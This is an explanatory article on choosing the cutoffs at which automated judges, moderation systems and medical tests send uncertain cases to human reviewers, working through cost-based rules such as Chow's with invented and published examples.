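# Setting escalation thresholds when automated judges hand uncertain cases to humans

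## What an escalation threshold decides

An automated judge is a model that returns a verdict on a case (an answer, an essay, an image) and a confidence score. Organizations use these judges because human judgment is slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of getting a language model to grade open-ended work, on four sets of tasks that experts had already graded. The simplest, a single scoring rubric, matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases but not all, and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Even a judge that is accurate on average makes many mistakes when it handles thousands of cases a day.

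Most systems give the judge three outcomes instead of two. The judge passes work that looks clearly sound, fails work that looks clearly faulty, and escalates everything in between to a human reviewer or sometimes to a stronger, more expensive model. The range of scores that leads to escalation is the gray zone. Cases that score below its lower cutoff pass automatically, and cases that score above its upper cutoff fail automatically. These two escalation thresholds determine how much people have to read and which mistakes go through unreviewed.

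Automated scoring systems handed uncertain cases to humans before language models existed. Burleigh describes two examples in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026). E-rater, an essay-scoring program, sends a response to a second human rater when scores differ by too much, and the Intelligent Essay Assessor sends people the responses it cannot score confidently. Breast screening programs in which two people read each mammogram have faced a similar problem, without any machine, when the readers disagreed.

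### Grading, moderation and essays

Developers of language models need to grade huge numbers of model outputs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible label and no text. The paper treats the largest probability as JEV's confidence. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, against about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it makes sense to keep JEV's verdict when its confidence is high and pay for GPT-6 when it is not. On 4,850 benchmark items, a threshold of 0.9 would keep 3,744 of JEV's verdicts, of which 94.7% are correct.

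Coverage is the share of cases the judge settles without escalation, here 77%. The accepted-case error rate is the share of those cases the judge gets wrong, here 5.3%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the same error rate in its account of "selective evaluation", in which a judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Neither measure covers what happens to the escalated cases. On the 1,106 items below Li and colleagues' threshold, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%, so escalating these items to GPT-6 would still leave a quarter of them with the wrong answer.

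TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes three possible outcomes when automated moderation systems check content before it goes up. If the systems find no violation, the content is published. If they find a potential violation, they either send the content to the safety team or remove it automatically. Automatic removal requires a high degree of confidence, and TikTok uses it for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity.

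Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. A company can therefore change the cutoffs for these actions without changing the model. The division of decisions between machines and reviewers is still changing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people keeping the most complex and high-impact decisions.

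Essay scoring is a little different because the outcome is a number of points. In spring 2024, an automated engine in Texas scored 9.69 million short answers and essays from the state's reading and writing tests. About 72% kept the engine's score, and a human score replaced it for the other 28%, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024). Some responses went to people at random, as a check, and some because they looked unusual. The largest group went because the engine's confidence fell in the lowest tenth. The agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that these responses often lie on the border between two score points, so a scale with several points has a gray zone around each border.

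The engine's confidence did pick out harder responses. On short answers, its score matched the human score exactly 87.1% of the time in the random sample and 72.5% in the low-confidence sample. Pairs of human raters also agreed less often in the low-confidence sample (78.9%, against 84.8% in the random sample). But "the lowest tenth" is a rule about workload, since it sends people roughly the same number of responses whether the engine is doing well or badly that year.

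### A day of 10,000 answers

A single invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A company runs a chatbot, and an automated judge checks 10,000 of the chatbot's answers a day for harmful errors. For each answer, the judge estimates the probability of such an error.

| Judge's probability of a fault | Answers | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 8,000 | 16 | 7,984 |
| 0.02 | 1,200 | 24 | 1,176 |
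| 0.10 | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 224 | 9,776 |

There are 224 faulty cases, meaning cases with the fault the judge is meant to detect. The judge's score is calibrated, so it matches how often answers with that score are faulty. For example, one in ten of the 500 answers scored 0.10 is faulty. Real scores are rarely this well calibrated.

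Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for escalation. A second judge could give every answer the same score, 0.0224, and pass them all. Its score would be calibrated, because 2.24% of the answers are faulty, and its verdicts would be right 97.8% of the time. The judge in the table would do hardly better, at 98.2%, if it failed every answer scoring above 0.5. But the second judge's score can't help the company choose which answers to escalate, because any threshold would send either all 10,000 to reviewers or none.

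The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) shows the difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.93 for the judge in the table and 0.5, no better than chance, for the judge with the constant score.

### Accurate judges with poor scores

Studies of real judges usually compute AUROC on the judge's own mistakes, measuring how often a right verdict carries higher confidence than a wrong one. Burleigh, at Khan Academy, measured this for three small language models. Each model decided whether students had met a criterion in 2,100 cases drawn from math conversations, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Three experts had rated every case, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

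| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | Distinct confidence values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 91.7% | 0.857 | 13 |
| Gemini Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 3 |
| GPT Nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 36 |

Gemini Lite is more accurate than GPT Nano but has the worst score of the three models. It gave almost every case a confidence near 100 and used only three distinct values, which leaves only two places to put a cutoff. Burleigh simulated sending each model's low-confidence cases to a larger model from the same company. For Claude and GPT, the combined system agreed with the experts about as well as the larger model alone, with no statistically detectable loss. For Gemini, the combined system did worse than the larger model alone at every threshold.

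I'd be wrong to call Gemini Lite's confidence empty, as the cases it did escalate were much harder than the ones it kept.

GPT Nano had the opposite problem. Its confidence scores ranked cases acceptably but understated its accuracy, and its best threshold escalated 47% of cases, compared with 7% for Claude Haiku. These results come from seven criteria on four math problems, with one wording of the confidence question, so the models may rank differently on other tasks.

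Even a single judge's confidence score can be useful on one task and worthless on another. Li and colleagues had JEV check 200 free-form responses for false statements, with no reference text. JEV was right 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.91. The AUROC of that confidence was 0.498, so it was no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. A threshold of 0.9 works well on their main benchmarks, but here it would let through many verdicts that are right only about half the time.

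### Why one cutoff is not enough

Suppose the chatbot company has a score as good as the one in the invented table but employs no reviewers. It needs a single cutoff, failing answers that score above it and passing those below. At 0.5, the judge fails 100 answers, 26 of which are sound (false fails), and passes 9,900, 150 of which are faulty (false passes). Lowering the cutoff to 0.05 cuts the false passes to 40 but raises the false fails to 616. Raising it to 0.80 leaves 2 false fails and 186 false passes.

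Any cutoff leaves some errors, because the middle groups contain both faulty and sound answers. Of the 200 answers at 0.30, 60 are faulty and 140 are sound, so any single verdict on the whole group is wrong at least 60 times. Only someone who can tell the faulty answers in the group from the sound ones will make fewer errors.

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this a tradeoff and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta's first report after the change showed half as many mistakes, but more violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A higher threshold would be expected to have these effects, but it is hard to tell how much of the change it caused,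 because Meta also loosened its hate speech rules and stopped scanning for minor violations.

A second cutoff lets a team control false passes and false fails separately. Lowering the lower cutoff reduces only false passes, while raising the upper cutoff reduces only false fails. Either change sends more cases to reviewers. Some moderation teams use each cutoff for a separate task, as *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes. For posts that users have reported, a model removes those it scores as harmful enough, and people review the rest. For the much larger number of new posts, a model skips those it scores as harmless enough, and people review the rest.

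### Two candidate gray zones

With reviewers available, the company might consider a narrow gray zone, from 0.20 to 0.80, or a wide one, from 0.05 to 0.80. If we assume for now that reviewers get every case right, we can work out everything else by adding up rows of the table.

| | Narrow zone (0.20 to 0.80) | Wide zone (0.05 to 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 200 + 60 = 260 | 500 + 200 + 60 = 760 |
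| False passes | 16 + 24 + 50 = 90 | 16 + 24 = 40 |
| False fails | 2 | 2 |
| Coverage | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| Accepted-case error rate | 92 of 9,740 (0.94%) | 42 of 9,240 (0.45%) |

The two zones differ only in their lower cutoff, so they produce the same number of false fails. Lowering the upper cutoff from 0.80 to 0.50 in either zone would remove 60 reviews a day and add 24 false fails.

A single confidence threshold, like the one Li and colleagues tested, also creates a gray zone with two edges. On a yes-or-no question, confidence below 0.9 means a probability of fault between 0.1 and 0.9. This rule escalates the same 260 invented answers as the narrow zone, because those at 0.10 have confidence of exactly 0.9 and so are not escalated. Its edges are symmetric, which suits a case where the two errors are equally bad.

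The error rates in the table depend heavily on the denominator. Under the narrow zone, fewer than 1% of the judge's own verdicts are wrong, yet 90 of the 224 faulty answers, or 40%, reach users. Meta's figures show the same effect for false fails. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were removed by mistake. A person whose post was removed will care more about the first figure. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the share of correct removals has since been about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

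Going from the narrow zone to the wide one adds 500 reviews a day. Reviewers would find 50 more harmful errors, but they would also read 450 more answers that had nothing wrong with them. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on what a missed error costs compared with a review, which the table doesn't show.

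## Working out the cutoffs from the costs of errors

Suppose the chatbot company decides that letting one harmful error through is as bad as paying for 100 reviews, and that rejecting one sound answer is as bad as paying for 10. Going from the narrow gray zone to the wide one then adds 500 reviews and prevents 50 false passes, which together are as bad as paying for 5,000 reviews. The wide zone would be the better choice as long as the company considered one false pass worse than paying for 10 reviews.

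The cutoffs come from making the same comparison for each score instead of for a whole zone. Let p be the probability that a case is faulty, A the cost of a false pass, B the cost of a false fail and R the cost of one review. In the example, A = 100, B = 10 and R = 1.

### Chow's rule

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule in a general form, in which a system should decline whenever the expected cost of its best verdict is higher than the cost of declining.

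For an automated judge, declining means escalating. If we start with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, each case has three possible costs:

- Passing it costs pA on average.
- Failing it costs (1 − p)B on average.
- Reviewing it costs R.

Passing is cheaper than reviewing when p is below R/A, and failing is cheaper than reviewing when p is above 1 − R/B. With the company's prices, the gray zone runs from 0.01 to 0.90.

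The zone is lopsided because a false pass costs ten times as much as a false fail. The judge needs 99% confidence to pass an answer but only 90% to fail one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that a single confidence threshold can't set both cutoffs.

Without reviewers, only the first two costs remain, and failing an answer has the lower expected cost when p is above B/(A + B), which is 0.091 here. Elkan (2001) derives this cutoff in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that it can be right to act as if a case belongs to the less likely class. For example, the company should fail the answers scored 0.10, even though nine in ten of them are sound.

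If both errors cost the same, Chow's rule reduces to one confidence threshold. For language models that carry out tasks, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) says a model should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. It also proves that biased confidence moves the cutoff by the size of the bias. If the right threshold is 0.80 and a model's confidence is 0.1 too high, the model escalates only when its true accuracy is below 0.70. The cost rises as the cutoff moves further from the right threshold in either direction.

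### Routing support tickets

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tried Chow's rule on 47,837 IT help desk requests, each belonging to one of eight categories. The paper used illustrative costs of 0 for sending a ticket to the right team, 1 for having a person sort it, and 5 for sending it to the wrong team. With these costs, software should route a ticket itself when its choice has at least a 0.80 chance of being right.

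A simple classifier based on word counts was right 84.7% of the time, so routing every ticket automatically cost 0.763 per ticket. Gupta tried five confidence cutoffs on a separate set of labeled tickets and picked 0.60, which had the lowest cost. On the test tickets, that cutoff lowered the cost to 0.472 per ticket, with 70.5% still routed automatically. With a cutoff of 0.80, the cost would have been 0.556.

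The 0.60 cutoff did better than the theoretical 0.80 because the classifier's scores were too low. Gupta's coverage and accuracy figures imply that the classifier was right on about 85% of tickets scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and about 73% of those scored between 0.50 and 0.60. A score close to 0.60 therefore corresponded to a true 80% chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities are wrong, which is one reason to calibrate scores on labeled cases before using the formulas.

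Gupta also tested four small or older language models, each with and without examples in the prompt. None got more than 48% of tickets right. After Gupta rescaled their confidence to match their accuracy, seven of the eight setups never reached 0.80 on any of the 1,000 test tickets, so at these prices they sent every ticket to a person. The eighth routed 19 tickets itself, all correctly.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

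Gupta assumed that people sort every escalated ticket correctly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops this assumption for software that reads fields from financial documents. The confidence threshold falls by the error rate that remains after review. If Gupta's human sorters got 5% of escalated tickets wrong, the threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.75.

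When the two kinds of error have different costs, we need two rates for the reviewer. Let m be the reviewer miss rate, the share of faulty cases the reviewer passes, and f the share of sound cases the reviewer fails. A review then costs

R + pmA + (1 − p)fB.

The lower cutoff is the value of p at which this equals pA, the cost of passing the case. The upper cutoff is the value at which it equals (1 − p)B, the cost of failing it. Solving the two equations gives

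lower cutoff = (R + fB) / ((1 − m)A + fB)

upper cutoff = ((1 − f)B − R) / ((1 − f)B + mA).

When m and f are zero, these cutoffs reduce to Chow's. Medicine has used the same formulas for decades. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) give them for a doctor who can treat a patient, leave the patient untreated or first order an imperfect test, which takes the place of the reviewer. They trace the formulas to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

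Suppose the company's reviewers miss 20% of faulty answers and fail 5% of sound ones. Then the lower cutoff rises from 0.01 to about 0.019, and the upper cutoff falls from 0.90 to about 0.288. The table shows the average cost per answer of each action.

| Judge's probability of a fault | Pass | Fail | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.20 | 9.98 | 1.54 | Pass |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 9.80 | 1.89 | Review |
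| 0.10 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 3.45 | Review |
| 0.30 | 30.00 | 7.00 | 7.35 | Fail |
| 0.60 | 60.00 | 4.00 | 13.20 | Fail |
| 0.95 | 95.00 | 0.50 | 20.03 | Fail |

The upper cutoff moves so far because reviewers miss some faulty answers. At a score of 0.60, a reviewer who passes one faulty answer in five lets through 12 faulty answers for every 100 reviewed, at a cost of 1,200. Failing all 100 automatically rejects 40 sound answers, at a cost of 400, so automatic rejection is cheaper at this score.

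Over a day of 10,000 answers, the three policies compare as follows. All three totals account for reviewers' mistakes, so the number of errors is an average.

| Policy | Reviews | False passes | False fails | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review, one cutoff at 0.091 | 0 | 40 | 616 | 10,160 |
| Perfect-reviewer zone, 0.01 to 0.90 | 1,960 | 50 | 91.5 | 7,875 |
| Corrected zone, 0.019 to 0.288 | 1,700 | 30.8 | 247.3 | 7,253 |

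If the company assumed its reviewers were perfect, it would expect the 0.01 to 0.90 zone to cost 3,580 a day, less than half the actual cost. This zone lets through more harmful errors than having no reviewers, because the reviewers pass some answers that the judge would have failed. The corrected zone has the fewest false passes and needs fewer reviews, but it rejects more sound answers.

No error costs could justify sending all answers scored from 0.01 to 0.90 to these reviewers. The company would publish an answer scored 0.90 that a reviewer passes, even though it has about a 65% chance of being faulty, and reject an answer scored 0.01 that a reviewer fails, which has only a 14% chance.

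The formulas treat m and f as fixed, but reviewers may miss more of the faulty cases that are also hard for the judge to spot, and they may get worse as escalations increase. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the best cutoff therefore depends on the reviewers' workload.

### When there should be no gray zone

As reviews become more expensive or less reliable, the two cutoffs move toward each other. They meet at B/(A + B), the cutoff the company would use without reviewers, because an automatic verdict is most expensive there. The gray zone exists only if

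R < (1 − m − f) × AB/(A + B).

The factor 1 − m − f is the Youden index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Böttcher and Felder show that a test's greatest possible benefit depends on it in the same way. In the example, the right-hand side is 9.1 for a perfect reviewer and 6.8 for the fallible ones. At the current price of 1, a reviewer who fails 5% of sound answers could miss up to 84% of faulty ones before the zone disappeared, though the zone would be very narrow by then, around 0.091.

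With a badly chosen zone, escalation can stop being worthwhile after a much smaller drop in reviewer accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows how to compute the break-even accuracy of reviewers for any fixed set of escalated cases. If the company kept the 0.01 to 0.90 zone, it would do worse than with no reviewers once its reviewers missed more than a third of faulty answers.

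*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) similarly calculates the break-even price of a review, which is about 2.7 for the corrected zone. Above this price, the company would need a smaller zone for review to be worthwhile.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a study of fraud detection, provides a check on the upper cutoff. Its simulations assume that a reviewer's decisions cost less on average than automatically rejecting every flagged transaction. In the running example, that assumption fails for answers scored 0.30 or higher.

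### When nobody knows the costs

An obvious objection is that nobody knows what a harmful error costs. The harm to a misled user and a reviewer's wages aren't in the same units, and Franc and colleagues give this as a reason to look for rules that don't need a price for review.

The company needs only two ratios: how many reviews it would do to prevent one false pass, and how many to prevent one false fail. These are enough because, as Elkan explains, costs don't have to be money, and multiplying all of them by the same number changes no decisions. Elkan also advises measuring every cost from the same starting point. If the cost of a false fail includes losing a customer, and a correct pass is also credited with keeping that customer, B is twice as large as it should be.

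Any cutoff implies how much worse one error is than another, even if nobody states the ratio. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor does a biopsy when the risk is above 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues say that people who don't know their threshold can't use a risk model to make decisions. Without a threshold, they can't tell whether a predicted risk of 40% is high, so the prediction doesn't help them decide.

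If reviewers are perfect, the cutoffs of a gray zone imply that a false pass costs as much as 1/(lower cutoff) reviews and a false fail as much as 1/(1 − upper cutoff) reviews. The narrow zone from the previous section, 0.20 to 0.80, implies that either error costs as much as 5 reviews. The wide zone, 0.05 to 0.80, implies 20 reviews for a false pass and 5 for a false fail. A manager who thinks 5 reviews is far too low for a harmful error can tell that the cutoff should move to widen the zone, even without knowing the exact cost.

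The ratios also don't have to be exact. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest finding the best choice for a range of prices, since the same choice often stays best across much of the range. The next table does this for the chatbot company. Each row shows the daily cost of a zone set using a different guess at the cost of a false pass, when the true cost is 100.

| Assumed cost of a false pass | Gray zone | Reviews a day | Actual daily cost |
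|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.176 to 0.739 | 260 | 11,282 |
| 50 | 0.037 to 0.436 | 700 | 7,455 |
| 100 | 0.019 to 0.288 | 1,700 | 7,253 |
| 200 | 0.009 to 0.172 | 1,700 | 7,253 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 to 0.041 | 9,200 | 20,740 |

Guessing half the true cost adds less than 3% to the total, and guessing double adds nothing because the same answers still go to review. Being wrong by a factor of ten in either direction is worse than having no reviewers. The company therefore needs to get the order of magnitude right, which is more reasonable to ask of managers than an exact price.

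Working out the cutoffs may still be hard. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that doctors have no agreed method for finding their treatment thresholds, despite several attempts to measure them.

### Error limits and review budgets

Many teams fix a tolerated error rate or a review budget instead of setting prices. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which settles the cases whose expected cost is below some cutoff and escalates those above it. The approaches differ only in how they set the cutoff, so we can work out the price that a given error rate or budget implies.

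Suppose the company asks for an accepted-case error rate of at most 1% and counts both kinds of error equally. It lets the judge settle the groups of answers in order of risk, starting with the safest. After adding the group scored 0.10, the judge is wrong on 0.94% of the answers it has settled. Adding the group scored 0.30 would raise this to 1.53%, so that group goes to review. The cutoff is therefore between a 10% and a 30% risk of a wrong verdict. By Chow's rule, a cutoff in that range implies that an error is only as bad as 3 to 10 reviews.

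A 1% limit applies to the average error rate across the cases the judge settles, so the riskiest of those cases can be much more likely to be wrong. Franc and colleagues show that the cutoff is never below the tolerated average. A 0.5% limit gives the wide zone and implies valuing each error at 10 to 20 reviews. If the company valued every error at 100 reviews, it would need a limit below 0.43%.

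The number of reviews that an error is implicitly worth also depends on how many easy cases there are. If the number of answers scored 0.002 doubled, the average would fall, and the judge could settle the 0.30 group as well without breaking the 1% limit. Each error would then be worth only about 3 reviews, even though nobody had changed the policy. Guaranteeing that a limit will hold on new cases is a separate statistical problem, which calibration has to address.

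Li and colleagues use a limit of this kind for their JEV judge, choosing the most permissive threshold at which escalating to GPT-6 loses no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for everything. They note that this sets a tolerance for lost accuracy, and that known error costs would lead to a different threshold. In their data, GPT-6 makes 7.3 fewer mistakes than JEV per 100 items when confidence is below 0.9. Escalation costs about $12 per 1,000 judgments, so by a rough estimate, escalating these items saves money if a wrong verdict costs more than about 16 cents.

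A company with a review budget doesn't need a price for review, but it still needs to know how bad the two errors are relative to each other. *MOBA* (2019) credits this approach to Pietraszek. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that when the budget is too small for every worthwhile review, the best policy is to escalate the cases with the largest expected saving. It also shows that each additional review saves at most as much as the one before.

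In the running example, reviewing an answer scored 0.10 saves 5.55 compared with the judge's best verdict, but reviewing one scored 0.02 saves only 0.11. With 500 reviews a day, the company would get 95% of the savings of 1,700. A budget of 500 implies that a false pass costs as much as 15 to 90 reviews.

If the number of answers scored 0.10 then doubled, the same budget would cover only half of them, and the implied cost of an error would fall to 15. Texas sends the lowest tenth of essays to people, so its implied cost of an error also changes with each year's essays.

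### Costs that differ between cases and people

So far, we have assumed that every false pass costs the same. Elkan gives an example where this is wrong. A bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate payment earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

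The chatbot company could likewise use one gray zone for restaurant tips and another for questions about drug doses. If a harmful error about doses cost 1,000, even answers scored 0.002 would be worth reviewing, and the judge should automatically fail those scored 0.10. Sorting answers by topic first would let the company apply these stricter cutoffs only to questions about doses. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* similarly concludes that no single confidence threshold is best for all fields in a document when the consequences of errors differ.

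People can also disagree about how bad the same error is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who treats it as nine times as bad. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so someone has to decide whose ratio to use.

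This matters most when the organization setting the cutoff doesn't bear the cost of errors. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the organization deploying a model would pay to avoid it. In their medical diagnosis example, malpractice suits have an average payout of about $500,000, and there is roughly one successful suit for every 1,500 misdiagnoses. This gives a price of $333 per misdiagnosis, which leaves out the harm to the other 1,499 patients.

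Suppose that 10 of the 100 units of harm from a false pass fall on the chatbot company, as refunds and complaints, and 90 fall on users. Counting only its own costs, the company would choose the zone in the first row of the previous table, which costs it 1,454 a day, over the corrected zone, which costs it 4,481. But the first zone lets through about 109 harmful errors a day instead of 31, which raises the total daily cost, including users' harm, from 7,253 to 11,282. A contract or regulator that limited false passes would push the company toward the cutoffs it would choose if it bore all the harm itself.

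## How medical tests define an indeterminate range

Medical laboratories usually set a gray zone by choosing an error rate they can tolerate, or the certainty a doctor needs before acting, rather than by quantifying the harm from errors. They report results in that zone as indeterminate, intermediate or equivocal. The same methods can set cutoffs for an automated judge, but some work badly when faults are rare.

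### Overlap and measurement noise

A result can be indeterminate because people with and without the disease can get the same score. Doctors measure p-tau217, a protein in the blood, to detect Alzheimer's disease. *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care* (Palmqvist, Warmenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found that people with chronic kidney disease also tend to have higher levels, whether or not they have Alzheimer's. Someone with kidney disease but no Alzheimer's can therefore have the same level as someone with Alzheimer's and healthy kidneys, and a more precise measurement wouldn't tell them apart.

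Measurement noise, where the same sample gives different results on different runs, is a separate problem that matters most close to a cutoff. *Analytical Validation of a DNA Methylation Biomarker Test* (Ghosal, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes EsoGuard, a test for cancer and precancerous changes in the esophagus. It measures methylation, a chemical change to DNA, in two genes called VIM and CCNA1, and is positive if more than 1% of the VIM readings or 0.5% of the CCNA1 readings show it. When the laboratory compared a new version of the test with the old one, the two versions disagreed on 3 of 77 samples, all with VIM levels of 1.1% or 1.2%. The new version measures each sample three times and uses the majority result.

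Coste and Pouchot show in *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* (2003) that the width of a gray zone depends on both kinds of variation, the distance between the average scores of sick and healthy people, and how many errors the doctor can accept. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for sick people is 2 higher. In a bell curve, 5% of scores lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and 5% lie more than 1.645 below it. To miss no more than 5% of sick people, the lower cutoff has to be 1.645 below their average. To wrongly diagnose no more than 5% of healthy people, the upper cutoff has to be 1.645 above theirs. The zone between the cutoffs is then 2 × 1.645 − 2 = 1.29 wide.

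Averaging four measurements of each person cuts the variance due to noise to a quarter but does not change the differences between people. The indeterminate zone shrinks from 1.29 to 0.08 if noise makes up 80% of the variance, but only to 1.03 if noise makes up 20%.

### The two-graph method

The two-graph ROC (TG-ROC) method plots sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) against every possible cutoff. The lower cutoff is the highest score that still gives 95% sensitivity, and the upper cutoff is the lowest score that gives 95% specificity. Some laboratories use 90% instead. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) calls TG-ROC the easiest and most widely applied of the three available methods.

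In *Availability and threshold of the vasoactive-inotropic score for predicting early extubation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a zone this way, which they call a gray zone, using data from 379 adults after heart valve surgery. The vasoactive-inotropic score adds up weighted doses of the drugs that support a patient's heart and blood pressure, and a high score predicts that the patient will need the breathing tube for more than eight hours.

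- Of the patients who needed the tube for longer, 95.5% scored above 11.5 and 94.4% above 12.5. Interpolating to 95% gives a lower cutoff of 12.
- Of the patients who came off it early, 88.4% scored below 16.5 and 97.3% below 17.5, which gives an upper cutoff of 17.2.

Almost half the patients, 187 of 379 (49.3%), were between the two cutoffs. The score is reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.864, but it could meet both 5% error limits only by leaving that many patients undecided.

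### The gray zone of Coste and Pouchot

A doctor with a positive result in hand wants to know how likely the patient is to be sick, which sensitivity and specificity don't tell them. Coste and Pouchot start from that probability. Their method has four steps, which Landsheer illustrates with a blood test for iron deficiency in children:

1. Estimate the probability of disease before the test. For these children it was 10%.
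2. Choose the probabilities needed to rule the disease in or out. Missing a deficient child has severe consequences, so the risk after a negative result could be at most 0.1%. Treating a healthy child has few side effects, so a 70% probability was enough after a positive one.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to find how informative the results have to be. Going from 10% to 70% takes a positive result that is 21 times as common among deficient children as among others. This ratio is called a likelihood ratio. Together, the two requirements imply a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%.
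4. Find the cutoffs that reach those two figures, as in the two-graph method.

The test had an AUROC of only 0.78, and 88% of the children fell in the gray zone. The two-graph method, set at 95%, left 72% undecided.

The cutoffs needed for a given level of certainty depend on the starting probability of disease, so they differ from place to place. Suppose a doctor wants a 95% probability of disease after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. If half the patients are sick, the test needs 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Landsheer calculates that if only 10% are sick, it needs 99.7% specificity but just 53% sensitivity.

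### The uncertain interval and the Youden index

Landsheer (2016), in *Interval of Uncertainty*, looks instead for the scores that are worst at telling sick from healthy. The method starts at the score that is equally common in the two groups, where their curves cross. This is also the cutoff that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The interval extends on both sides of the crossing as long as the test does little better than chance inside it. By default, that means a sensitivity and a specificity of 55% among the people in the interval.

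A poster from Oxford University proposes a similar rule using likelihood ratios, in which a result is intermediate if it would neither double nor halve the odds of disease.

The curves for sick and healthy people cross at the score that is equally common in both groups. That score leaves the probability of disease where it was before the test. If the probability was 10%, nine in ten people with this score are healthy, so a doctor who sends them all home will usually be right. Landsheer says that a decision made at the crossing is no better than flipping a coin, but that is true only if half the patients are sick.

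### One data set, three zones

Landsheer ran all three methods on blood tests from 209 women, 75 of whom carried the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Carriers tend to have more of the enzyme creatine kinase in their blood. The figures come from bell curves fitted to the data.

| | Two-graph method | Gray zone | Uncertain interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user fixes | 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 95% probability after a positive, 5% after a negative | 60% sensitivity and specificity inside the interval |
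| Women left undecided | 53% | 42% | 20% |
| Accuracy for the others | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Correct decisions, as a share of all women | 42% | 51% | 68% |

Landsheer counts the last row in favor of the uncertain interval. But a single cutoff with no gray zone classified 83% of the women correctly, a higher share than any of the three. This measure counts every undecided woman as a failure, so having no gray zone will always score better. It can't show whether a zone is worthwhile, because that depends on what happens to the undecided women next.

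According to its developers, the two-graph method guarantees at least 95% sensitivity and specificity for results outside the zone, but it didn't do so here. The upper cutoff limits false positives to 5% of all non-carriers, but 65% of non-carriers were inside the zone. One in seven of the 35% outside it were therefore false positives, which made specificity 86%. Sensitivity was higher, at 93%, because fewer carriers were in the zone.

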